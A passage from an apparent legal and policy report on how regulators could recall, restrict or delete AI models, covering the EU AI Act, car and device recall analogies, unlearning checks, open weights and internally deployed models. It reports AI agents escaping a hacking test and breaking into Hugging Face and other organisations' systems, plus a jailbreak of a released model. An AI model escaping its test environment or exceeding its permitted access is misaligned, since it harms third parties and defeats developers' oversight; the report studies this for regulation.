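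If a maker refuses, the FDA can order a recall under section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It must first find a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm to health or death. The agency's rules for using the power are in Part 810 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The process has two stages:

- The FDA orders the company to stop distributing the device at once, to notify health professionals and the hospitals and clinics that use it, and to tell them to stop using it.
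- The company can have a hearing within 10 days of that order. After giving it that opportunity, the FDA can extend the order to a recall, with a timetable and progress reports.

The company therefore has to stop supply before it can argue its case, but the agency cannot order a recall until the company has had that chance. The provisional orders in the FRONTIER Act, one of the two House bills, work similarly.

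The FDA's recall power has two limits. The FDA cannot order devices to be taken back from individual patients, although its order must provide for patients to be told of the risk. It also cannot order a device to be taken from a hospital if it decides that removing the device would endanger health more than leaving it in place. The second limit would be useful in a law on AI models. If a hospital relied on Brindle-2 to sort urgent scans, switching it off overnight might do more harm than the fault that worried the regulator. Article 93 of the AI Act has no such rule, although the Commission would have to consider this harm when deciding whether a recall is appropriate.

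The FDA seldom uses its power to order recalls of medical devices. Device makers probably cooperate partly because they will need the agency's permission to sell their next device. European and American regulators have less influence over AI developers, who generally do not need approval before they release a model.

### Would this work for a frontier model?

Car recalls depend partly on knowing where the cars are. Each car has a unique vehicle identification number, which Tesla included in its letters to owners. Tesla found the affected cars through its manufacturing and software records. Brindle can repair Brindle-2 without knowing who uses it, because it can replace the model on its servers for everyone at once. Pupils who use Oakwell's homework helper, for example, would get the repair through Oakwell. Anthropic had a harder task in June 2026 because the American order depended on who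 each user was.

Nothing comparable exists for Brindle-1, the model whose weights Brindle published. Brindle could publish a warning and a repaired version, but it could not make anyone install the repaired version or count how many people did.

The duty to report defects is weaker for models than for cars. The AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports of serious incidents, whereas a carmaker must report a defect even if it has hurt nobody, as in the FSD Beta recall. If Brindle's testers found that Brindle-2 could guide amateurs through a hospital's network, Brindle might have no duty to file an incident report until somebody used the model that way.

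Even a duty to report defects would be only as good as the maker's knowledge. NHTSA partly avoids this problem by finding defects itself.

It is also harder to agree on what counts as a defect in a model. NHTSA treats a defect as an unreasonable risk to safety, and it could compare FSD Beta with traffic law. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. The June dispute over Fable 5 was partly about whether a narrow jailbreak was a defect.

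That difficulty may matter less than it seems, because Tesla and NHTSA did not agree either and the cars still got an update. The car system has a public procedure that ends in a decision, and a maker can estimate how that decision would go. The Autopilot recall is also a useful starting point for models because it treats poor protection against foreseeable misuse as a defect. A regulator would then have to decide how much protection is enough, which is difficult, but NHTSA faces the same question about how insistently a car should warn its driver.

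Regulators can test models, in some respects more thoroughly than they can test cars. The AI Office can demand a model's weights and a version without filters. But a test that finds no fault is less conclusive for a model than for a car. Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, despite long outside testing before it.

Developers can also change a model overnight, so the version a regulator tested may no longer exist. NHTSA met the same problem when Tesla altered the sensitivity of one of its new warnings after the recall. Under a law like the one for cars, Brindle would have to declare a safety repair, describe it, and report each quarter how many customers were using the repaired version. It can now change a filter without telling anyone outside the company.

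The last condition is a remedy that leaves people with something that works. A driver whose car gets an update can keep using it, and the law provides for a replacement or refund if the repair fails. For models they host, developers can similarly add a filter, disable one ability or send risky requests to an older model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But if the developer has to switch the whole model off, Article 93 gives Oakwell no right to a substitute or a refund, so it would have to rely on its contract with Brindle.

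This condition also helps explain why so many recalls are voluntary. Tesla could accept two recalls it disagreed with because each required only a software update. An AI developer might be equally willing to improve a filter if a regulator asked. If asked to switch off its best model, it would have much more to lose and far more reason to make the regulator prove its case.

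## What exactly must be switched off or deleted?

It is harder to tell what an order against "Brindle-2" covers than which cars a recall covers, because the name can refer to dozens of files. Brindle updates the model every few weeks, keeps snapshots from its training and runs a compressed copy to save money. Some customers have trained their own variants, and Brindle has used the model's answers to train a smaller one. If an order covers only the version running that day, Brindle could release a nearly identical one the next morning. An order covering everything descended from Brindle-2 may end products unrelated to the fault.

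The scope of the order should depend on the reason for it. If Brindle-2 helps amateurs attack hospitals, the order needs to cover every version that can still do so, but the training data may be harmless. If the problem is stolen medical records, the order needs to cover the data, the snapshots and any later model built from them.

### When a changed model counts as a new one

The AI Act does not specify when a changed model becomes a different model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) come closest to an answer. They give the Commission's reading of the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. The Commission wrote them to tell companies who must document a model and manage its risks, not to define a recall. Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, exactly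 a year later, so either that date is a mistake or a newer text exists.

In the 2025 text, a model's lifecycle begins with its "large pre-training run", the main training on a large body of data. Whatever the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, it remains the same model. Brindle-2's monthly updates, its compressed copy and a version trained to refuse more requests would all be Brindle-2, so a recall request would cover them all. Brindle could not avoid the request by changing the name.

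The broad reading also creates a problem for Brindle, because it covers a repaired Brindle-2. Unless the request states what would allow the model to return, Brindle cannot tell whether its repaired version is lawful.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 separately, although they share an underlying model and the Commission would probably treat them as one. Commerce could therefore let selected organisations use Mythos 5 while Fable 5 stayed offline.

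It is less clear what happens to a smaller model that Brindle distils from Brindle-2's answers. The European Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends, which suggests the smaller model might belong to the same life cycle as Brindle-2.

The Commission's rules for counting computing power support the opposite conclusion. A provider must count this power to see whether its model exceeds 10^25 operations, above which the Act presumes systemic risk. If the provider merges existing weights into a model or starts training from them, it must include the computing power that produced them. If it instead distils a model from a parent model's answers, it need not include the power used to train the parent. The Commission therefore treats reuse of weights more strictly than reuse of answers. Brindle could use this to argue that its smaller model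 is separate, so a request meant to include that model should name it.

### When another company makes the change

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

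If Brindle-2 took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, a customer would have to spend more than 2 × 10^25 on changing it. A customer that cannot find out or estimate Brindle's figure uses a third of a legal threshold instead:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model has systemic risk;
- about 3.3 × 10^22 operations if it does not.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifications are large enough to make a company a provider "only in exceptional circumstances".

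Computing power is a poor measure of danger, though, because a little extra training can strip a model's safeguards. The guidelines call the one-third line "indicative", and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the Commission would judge modifications case by case. The Commission could therefore treat a small modification as significant. The FAQ presents the one-third line more like a fixed rule, and a company would quote it in its defence.

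This matters for recalls because the Commission can address Article 93 requests only to providers. Suppose a hobbyist downloads an open-weight Brindle model, removes its safeguards and publishes the result. The hobbyist is far below the one-third line and probably isn't a provider. Brindle is a provider but has no control over the hobbyist's copy. If a company builds the altered model into a chatbot, a national authority can act against the chatbot, provided it breaks a rule the authority can enforce. If nobody builds the model into a chatbot, the Commission may have no one to send a request to.

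Customers can also fine-tune a model through the provider's API, which means training it further on their own examples. Oakwell might send Brindle 10,000 marked essays, and Brindle would train a copy that only Oakwell can use. The European Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the provider has modified the model. Brindle keeps the weights, so Oakwell's copy would probably count as another version of Brindle-2, and a recall would include it.

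### Where the definitions fit badly

The AI Act's definitions of recall and withdrawal were written for AI systems, and applying them to a model raises several problems.

One aim of a recall is to return the product to its provider. Returning a model achieves nothing, because Brindle already has the weights and anyone who sends back a file can keep a copy. Disabling the model makes sense when the provider runs it.

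The word "deployers" in the definition of recall is also a poor fit for models. A deployer uses an AI system, whereas Brindle's API customers mostly build their own. On a literal reading, Oakwell is not a deployer of Brindle-2, so a recall that covered only deployers would miss the model's main customers. The sensible reading is that a model recall disables the model for everyone the provider has supplied it to, including companies that build on it.

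Withdrawal is harder to interpret, but it is better read as a ban on supplying new customers. It aims to stop a system "in the supply chain" from being made available, which suits goods in a warehouse. Brindle-2 is not held as stock, and every answer it gives is arguably a new supply. On that view, a withdrawal would end all use, as a recall would. But Article 93 lists the two separately, so the legislators presumably meant different things.

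Even on that reading, it is unclear whether Brindle-2 gains a customer if a new school buys Oakwell's homework helper after the withdrawal. Oakwell already had a contract with Brindle, but the school is new to the model. The European Commission treats building a model into a chatbot as one way of placing it on the market, so it could argue that each new school receives the model too. Oakwell could answer that it supplies a homework helper, not the model, and that its own access has not changed. The Commission could settle this by stating in its request whether existing customers may take on new customers of their own.

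The Commission uses the words loosely. Its summary of Article 93 in the guidelines includes the phrase "recalling the model from the market", which mixes ending new supply with disabling what people already have.

### The same model in six places

Suppose Brindle now offers Brindle-2 in Brindle Chat, through its API and through two cloud companies. The first cloud company passes its customers' requests to Brindle's servers. The second runs a copy of the weights in its own data centres. Oakwell and others have fine-tuned copies on Brindle's servers. Brindle has also published Brindle-2 Mini, a smaller model, as open weights.

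The table assumes that each order covers all of these versions, and that the restriction allows only vetted security firms to have the model. The first three remedies are available under Article 93, but a destruction order would have to come from somewhere else, such as a data protection authority or a court.

| Where the model is | Restriction | Withdrawal | Recall | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
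| Brindle Chat | Brindle moves ordinary users to another model | New users get another model; existing users keep Brindle-2 | Brindle turns Brindle-2 off for all users | Brindle deletes the weights and cannot turn Brindle-2 back on |
| Brindle's API | Brindle checks its customers and refuses the rest | Brindle accepts no new customers | Brindle refuses every request | Customers need another model for good |
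| Reseller that passes requests to Brindle | The reseller has to check customers, because Brindle doesn't know them | The reseller accepts no new customers | Brindle can cut the reseller off without its help | The reseller has no weights to delete |
| Reseller with its own copy | The reseller has to check customers | The reseller accepts no new customers | The reseller has to turn its copy off | The reseller has to delete its copy and backups |
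| Customers' fine-tuned copies on Brindle's servers | Only vetted firms keep theirs | Customers keep theirs, but new customers cannot have one | Brindle turns them off | Brindle deletes them, and customers lose that training |
| Brindle-2 Mini (open weights) | Brindle can check who downloads it from Brindle, but not who gets it elsewhere | Brindle stops publishing it, but other people's copies still circulate | Brindle can ask people to delete it, but cannot make them | Brindle deletes its own copy, and everyone else's still works |

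For the first three rows, a recall means changing settings on Brindle's servers. The fourth row depends on the second reseller. An order addressed to Brindle does not bind that reseller, so Brindle would have to rely on its contract. That worked in June. On the evening of the order, Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", TimesLIVE reports. Amazon had good commercial reasons to cooperate. A reseller in a dispute with Brindle over money might be slower, so a regulator should ask at the start who else holds the weights.

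A company abroad could also undermine a withdrawal. Suppose Brindle stops supplying the EU and its contracts now clearly rule out any use there, but a Canadian company builds Brindle-2 into an app and sells it in Portugal. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the Canadian company then becomes the provider of the model in the EU. The Commission can send it an Article 93 request, but the company may not know how to repair a model it did not train.

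### Why nobody can recall open weights

A recall depends on someone being able to disable the product. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that this is simple for a model in a data centre, because the operator can disconnect users. On a customer's own machine, a shutdown command works only if it can reach the machine and the customer doesn't block it. Brindle has no connection to a computer running Brindle-2 Mini. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point made a similar point to ITPro about AI on phones, laptops and company networks: "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

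The licence is a further obstacle. To count as free and open-source under the AI Act, a model must come with permission to use, change and share it. The European Commission takes this to mean that the provider will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict use, apart from requirements such as giving credit. Brindle would therefore be asking people to delete something it had told them they could keep. A licence may include specific safety terms against dangerous uses, so Brindle might be able to sue someone who used Mini to attack a hospital, but it would have a much weaker case against a university that uses Mini to sort old photographs.

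An order could still do several useful things:

- **Hosting sites.** Removing the model from sites such as Hugging Face would at least make it harder to find. Under the guidelines, however, the provider is the company that uploads a model and not the site that hosts it, so the Commission could not send the site an Article 93 request.
- **Later versions.** Brindle could be the only company able to improve Mini substantially. A ban on publishing further versions would leave existing copies to age while newer models overtake them.
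- **Commercial users.** A company that sells a product in the EU has an address and something to lose. National authorities can act against products that contain Mini if those products break the rules.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". Data centres are the obvious chokepoint for a large model, but a small model that runs on a laptop may not have one.

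Italy's block on DeepSeek's service left the company's published weights available for download. That suited an order concerned with data going to China. If the worry had been that the model helped hackers, the order would have missed the copies they were most likely to use.

Regulators sometimes want to stop a capability rather than a particular model, which is harder still. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had used an early version of Mythos to find bugs. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, its chief technology officer, Krikorian, argued that an export control "only works on something that lives in one place". In the week of the June order, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai released new models, Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, that anyone could download. He also cited a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack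 in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in three.

A difference of one attempt in ten is very weak evidence, and Krikorian concedes that none of this proves the other models equal Mythos. He also accepts that an export control can gain time. The comparison still matters when deciding what an order should name. If several models can do the same harm, recalling one mostly inconveniences its customers, unless the regulator acts on the others too.

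### Removing data from a finished model

When the problem is the data, a company will want to keep the model and remove only the tainted part. It can attempt this in three ways.

**Full retraining** is the most reliable method. Brindle deletes the stolen medical records from its dataset and trains a new model from the beginning. If it has found every copy of the records, the new model cannot have learned from them. But retraining costs about as much as the first training, and Brindle has to repeat its tests on the new model. It must also check the rest of its dataset for text that Brindle-2 wrote, because some of it might repeat the records.

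**Training in separable parts** reduces the computation needed for retraining. Brindle could divide its data into 20 parts, train a separate model on each, and combine their answers, for instance by a vote. If the records are all in one part, Brindle retrains only one of the 20 models. It can reduce the computation further by keeping snapshots and restarting from the last one taken before the records were added.

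The saving shrinks if the records are scattered. If 10 stolen documents are spread at random over 20 parts, about 8 parts on average contain at least one. With 100 documents, nearly all 20 do. The method therefore works best if a company keeps data from the same source together, for example by putting all of one hospital's records in one part. Each of the 20 models also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which makes it weaker, and Brindle has to choose this design before training starts. Developers normally train a large language model as a single network, and the method does not help with a model that has already been trained that way.

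**Approximate unlearning** changes the finished model instead. Brindle trains it a little more, rewarding it for not reproducing the records and for still answering everything else well. This costs far less than retraining, but a model can learn not to repeat information it still retains, much as a filter hides an answer that the model could still give.

A regulator could test for this in two ways. Suppose Brindle has unlearned 1,000 patients' records. In the first test, a tester briefly retrains the model on 100 of them and then asks about the other 900. If the model reproduces many of those 900, which were not in the retraining, it must have kept them all along. The tester should do the same with a model that had never been trained on any of the records, to rule out lucky guesses.

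The second test is to compress the model. Unlearning often changes each weight only slightly, and compression rounds the weights off. If a weight was 0.412 before unlearning and 0.431 afterwards, both values become 0.4 when rounded to one decimal place. If this happens to enough weights, the compressed model behaves as if the unlearning had never taken place. Companies routinely compress models to make them cheaper to run, so Brindle could bring the records back by accident.

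Researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned material by both methods, so a model does not pass just by declining to answer questions about the records. Even a model that passes could fail a test nobody has tried yet, whereas full retraining does not depend on which tests people think to run.

Whether unlearning is enough also depends on the order. A European data protection authority might accept unlearning that survives hard tests, but unlearning would not satisfy an order worded like the FTC's against Everalbum, because later training does not change how a company first developed a model.

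Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a provider that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 does not always have to retrain it or make it unlearn data. The provider is exempt, for example, when information about the training data is missing or finding it would be a disproportionate burden. It must disclose and justify its reliance on the exemption in its copyright policy and training summary. The guidelines apply only to the AI Act, so a data protection authority could still order the same company to retrain the model.

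Unlearning is less promising for removing a dangerous ability. Brindle can list the stolen records, but not the documents from which Brindle-2 learned to break into networks, because much of that skill comes from ordinary programming knowledge. If Brindle removed all of that knowledge, the model could no longer write software.

### Proving that the weights are gone

Anyone can check a recall from outside the company. An official in Brussels can open Brindle Chat, send a request through the API, and try both resellers. Deletion is much harder to check, because a copy of Brindle-2 might still be on a disk in a drawer.

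With preparation, a company could make its claim more believable. It could keep an inventory of every weights file, including snapshots, backups, compressed copies and customers' variants, and record which file each one came from. It could also give the regulator a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from its contents, so that an inspector could search the company's storage for matching files. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the search would find forgotten copies more easily than hidden ones.

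Second, the company could keep the weights encrypted and hold the keys in secure hardware. Destroying the keys would then make every encrypted copy useless, including any the company has lost track of. This works only if no unencrypted copy ever left the system, so an inspector would also have to examine the access records. Brindle keeps those records itself, and an employee who wanted to hide a copy might be able to alter them.

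Third, a regulator could look for signs that the company is still using the model. Before the deletion, it could record how Brindle-2 answers several hundred unusual questions. If a later Brindle product gives the same odd answers, including the same mistakes, the regulator has reason to investigate. If it can get the later product's weights, it could compare them with a sealed copy of Brindle-2's, because a model made by lightly retraining Brindle-2 would still closely resemble it.

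The third method requires somebody to keep a copy, which a strict destruction order would forbid. Destroying everything at once would also destroy evidence of what the company did, which the company might need for an appeal. It would be better to recall the model first, then have the company delete its working copies and leave one encrypted copy with a court or an independent custodian until the case ends. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would require a company to preserve its weights after a shutdown, but would leave them with the company.

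None of this proves that no copy exists, but it makes cheating harder, and several people would probably have to keep the secret. The sworn statements that the FTC relies on may be enough for a company with a reputation to protect and many employees who could report it, though the Cambridge Analytica case showed that a promise of deletion can be unreliable.

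## Do the powers reach models used only inside their developers?

An official who has ordered a recall of Brindle-2 can check compliance from outside the company by trying to use the model. Suppose Brindle has also trained a stronger model, Brindle-3, that only its own engineers use, to write code and run experiments. Nobody outside the company can try it, and few people may know it exists.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model or system available only within the company that developed it. This is common. Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a chapter of a legal commentary, reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. The chapter also cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that developers' internal models were on average about two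 months ahead of public ones in early 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability, the company's agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Two OpenAI models powered the agents, according to Tech Policy Press, and KultureGeek reports that several hundred AI agents took part. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that, according to OpenAI's later technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

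OpenAI may have had an earlier warning. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that safety experts who examined the case found OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communication during tests in May and let training continue.

Other developers have had similar accidents. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic's testing partner set up an evaluation wrongly and gave Claude real internet access, and the model got into three organisations' systems. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

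### Where the AI Act stops

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on a company placing the model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. According to Huxiu's commentary, Article 3(63) excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, and a provider is a company that places a model on the market. So on a literal reading, if Brindle never supplies Brindle-3, the model is not a general-purpose model and Brindle is not its provider. The commentary blames this on legislators having had finished models in mind.

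Article 2 contains two further exemptions:

- Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before the company places it on the market or puts it into service.

Article 2(8) does not exempt tests of a model already on the market, so Brindle could not rely on it if its testers lost control of Brindle-2. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it poorly describes an agent's escape.

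The Article 2(6) exemption applies only when scientific research is the sole purpose. The Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research but defines neither. Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, where scientific research takes place on a small scale under controlled conditions and product research aims to develop or improve something a company makes. By that standard, the exemption would cover Brindle training a deliberately deceptive model to study deception, but not using Brindle-3 to help build Brindle-4.

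Brindle would prefer a comparison with the GDPR, where scientific research has a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work. The chemicals comparison would also count against a company whose agents had escaped, because a test that reaches someone else's network is hard to describe as taking place under controlled conditions.

### What recital 97 adds

Recital 97, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, deals directly with companies that use their own models. It makes four relevant points:

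- If a company builds its own model into its own AI system, and then supplies that system or puts it into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
- The duties do not apply if the company uses the model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.
- Models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.
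- The definition of a general-purpose model does not cover models that a company uses only for research, development and prototyping before placing them on the market.

Law firms disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* advises that it generally does not, unless the model is essential to a product or service or affects individuals. Freshfields notes that the European Commission's guidelines list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

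Pistillo makes a stronger argument for coverage. Engineers usually connect a model to an interface, company files and tools, which turns it into an AI system. Under the definition that Springlex reproduces, putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union". Once Brindle puts a system built on Brindle-3 into service this way, recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover weak systems that a company uses internally but leave out the most capable models.

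The argument works well for everyday use but less well for testing. Testers also connect models to tools, so if that were enough, Article 2(8) would exempt hardly any tests of AI agents. The definition also requires use for the system's intended purpose, and a test normally comes before that. Location also matters, since an engineer who uses Brindle-3 in California is not using it in the EU. Pistillo suggests the Act might still apply if the engineer sends the system's output to colleagues in Europe who use it.

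The table shows how these rules apply to Brindle-3, assuming that the model has systemic risk, that Brindle has not released it, and that staff in Dublin use it.

| What Brindle does with Brindle-3 | Does the AI Act apply to the model? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests it in a sealed environment | Probably not | Article 2(8) exempts testing before release |
| Answers customers' questions with it | Probably | The model is essential to a service |
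| Ranks job applicants with it | Probably | The model affects people's rights |
| Summarises staff meetings with it | Unclear | This is a purely internal process, but recital 97 says that models with systemic risk are always subject to the duties |
| Designs Brindle-4 with it | Disputed | Pistillo considers product research covered once the model is in use, but the definition of a model leaves out research before release |
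| Loses control of it in a test, and it breaks into a Portuguese company | Disputed | A Commission official thinks the Act applies, and some lawyers do not |

### The duty to manage risks from development

Article 55 requires a provider to assess and reduce the systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its supply and use. A duty about development would achieve little if it started only when development was over. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) describes the Commission's view the same way.

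A company that never releases a model can argue that the Act's duties never began. If it does release the model, the Commission could ask how it had managed the risks since training began, and could fine it for having done nothing.

The guidelines are more useful to the Commission when an internal model is related to a public one. If Brindle's engineers use an unfiltered version of Brindle-2, the guidelines count it as the same model because both come from the same pre-training run, and Brindle already has duties for that model. It could therefore matter a good deal whether OpenAI's research model came from the same pre-training run as a model on sale.

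The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, also covers some activity inside companies. Pistillo notes that it lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. It also requires signatories to describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, but that description goes in a Model Report, which is due when they place a model on the market. For a model in internal use, the main document is the company's general safety framework, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). The developer also decides which changes to a model are large enough to require a new assessment.

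Reports of serious incidents, by contrast, are due throughout a model's life. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that hosts software packages. If the Commission agrees that the report was required, it already thinks the reporting duty can apply to an accident during testing.

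### The Commission's position and its critics

Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying in October 2026 that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

Constantin reported that some lawyers dispute this, arguing that the research exemption covers testing. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus about models still in testing. He described the Act as product legislation built around terms such as "placing on the market".

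The official's claim that the model lost its testing exemption is easier to defend than the claim that it was placed on the market. Article 2(8) exempts testing, and an agent moving through another company's network is no longer only being tested. But losing the exemption does not put the model on the market. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI did not supply its research model to Hugging Face in any ordinary sense. OpenAI may have to pay for damage the model caused, but that would not mean it had supplied the model.

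The Commission would do better to rely on recital 97, on Article 55's reference to development, or on a link between the research model and one already on sale. Of these, the Article 55 argument is closest to the view of Bloomberg's sources that the companies may have failed to assess risks during internal research.

The official's test also requires an effect on the EU market, and Hugging Face is an American company. That may be why the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

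The official's position has the practical advantage of letting companies run experiments without answering to the Commission for each one, but the Act would begin to apply only after an escape. If an employee warned the AI Office that Brindle was testing Brindle-3 on badly isolated computers, the Office would have to wait for an accident before it could act. No court had ruled on the dispute by 6 December 2026. The formal proceedings that Bloomberg's sources expect may give a court its first opportunity to do so.

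### Recalling a model that nobody has

Even if the Act applies to Brindle-3, Article 93's measures were designed for models that people outside the company can use. A request to restrict Brindle-3's availability on the market would change nothing, because it is not available there, but a withdrawal could stop Brindle from releasing it later.

Recall is the hardest power to apply. The Act's definition concerns systems that deployers already have. Pistillo notes that a company using its own system could itself be a deployer. On that reading, recalling Brindle-3 would mean switching it off for Brindle's own staff. This is far from the ordinary meaning of "recall", and Brindle would probably contest it.

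The power to require mitigation fits better because Article 93(1)(b) does not mention the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could limit a model's internet access until the company had dealt with the safety problems. They might also require Brindle to run its tests on separate computers and have an outside expert check the isolation. But the AI Office would first have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern of systemic risk. Brindle could refuse to cooperate, arguing that the Act does not apply to Brindle-3, and the dispute would then go to court before the Office had examined the model.

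Pandit also warned that a company can say it has shut one model down and is using another. Customers would notice if this claim were false for a public model, but only employees would know if it were false for an internal one. A request should therefore cover the conditions of testing and not just the name of one model.

Destruction powers are easier to apply, since they usually depend on how a company built a model and not on who uses it. The FTC's order against Everalbum, for example, did not distinguish between models the company sold and those it didn't sell. A European data protection authority could likewise act over unlawful training without waiting for a release. Neither power would apply if Brindle had trained Brindle-3 lawfully but tested it carelessly.

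### Internal use in American law

California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. According to Kwon and Casper, developers must send the state confidential summaries of those risks every quarter and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act has similar reporting rules but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and it will also require them to register.

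Both laws use undefined words such as "extensively" to describe which internal use counts. The state receives summaries without the underlying test results and has no independent way to verify the summaries. New York will learn from registration which companies develop frontier models, but not which models they use internally. According to Huxiu's commentary, Illinois's law goes further by applying to development as well as deployment.

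The bills in Congress differ sharply on whether they cover models used only inside their developers. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that companies offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast. A research model that is not for sale would also not meet the bill's revenue threshold, so the bill probably would not have covered the model with the broadest role at Hugging Face.

The Kill Switch Act also excludes incidents during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and other structured testing. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies because the break-in began inside an evaluation, and the government could reply that the damage happened outside it. The bill does not clearly settle which would be right.

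The FRONTIER Act, the rival House bill, would also cover development and internal use. Its threshold is computing power, not revenue, so a company could not avoid it by keeping a model to itself. But the commerce secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Hugging Face break-in caused far less harm than the bill's definition describes. The secretary could still cite the break-in as evidence of what the same agents might do next, particularly as that definition includes models that escape their developer's control.

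An earlier Senate proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, took the opposite approach. Kwon and Casper explain that it would have let regulators request a company's code, data and weights, but would have let them enforce the rules only when the company released a system.

Export law has already restricted the use of models inside a developer. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from the company's two newest models. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague can count as an export even if the company never releases the model, so Commerce could send a similar letter about Brindle-3.

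The legal basis might even be firmer for some staff than for customers, because an engineer who handles the weights receives the model's files, while a customer gets only its answers. But nationality has little to do with whether a test is safe, and American engineers could have gone on running the same tests on the same computers.

### Should the powers go further?

The main argument for extending the powers to internal models is that these can be more dangerous than public ones. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which companies train to comply with any request, and internal systems that can run code on company servers or start training new models. A public chatbot normally has filters and lacks this access.

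Regulators also learn less about internal models, because these models have no customers to complain and no outside researchers to find faults. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, since an authority needs information to start an inquiry but often can get that information only through an inquiry. They compare AI with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial plans before testing begins.

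The best argument against extending the powers is that doing so might discourage safety testing. OpenAI was measuring how dangerous its models were, which is what regulators want developers to do. If a company risked losing a model whenever an evaluation went wrong, it might run fewer evaluations or choose easier ones. Safety researchers also need to build flawed models on purpose, and a regulator that could stop any dangerous experiment might stop useful ones.

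It is also hard to decide when a rule for internal models should apply. A public model has a release date, but engineers may adjust an internal one every day and connect it to new tools. Assessing every change would be unworkable, but if the duty covers only important changes, the company decides which ones are important.

Other laws already deal with some of the harm. If a person had broken into Hugging Face in the same way, several criminal laws would have applied, as Huxiu's commentary notes. Victims can also sue, though Gori told Soares that under the EU's Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Courts would then have to decide whether to accept a developer's statement that it did not want the escape or to examine what it did to prevent one. Victims may also choose not to sue. Hugging Face did not publicly seek to hold OpenAI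 liable and instead worked with it to repair the damage.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) argued that the words "own use" in the AI Act, and similar wording in a Texas bill, could reasonably cover internal deployment. But they did not recommend stretching existing laws to cover it. That caution still makes sense, because a court might reject the Commission's reading, and companies would then know that the Act did not reach their internal models.

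An amendment that explicitly covered internal use would be safer. It could apply only to tests of hacking and similar abilities in the most capable models, leaving most research unaffected. Developers would have to isolate those tests, keep records and report any escape, and the authority could suspend testing until they had fixed the fault. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, similarly favours clearer rules and deterrent fines over a ban on research.

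An authority with that power would still depend on someone telling it about the tests. Employees are the most likely source. Kwon and Casper found that SB 53 protects some employees who report problems, while the RAISE Act, as it stood in January 2026, protected none.

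## Can these procedures keep up with fast-spreading harm?

An authority that hears about a dangerous model may still act too late to prevent most of the damage. The time that matters runs from the first harm until users lose the dangerous product or get a safe one. Delay can build up in four places:

- before the authority learns of the harm;
- before it takes a first formal step, such as sending a request for information;
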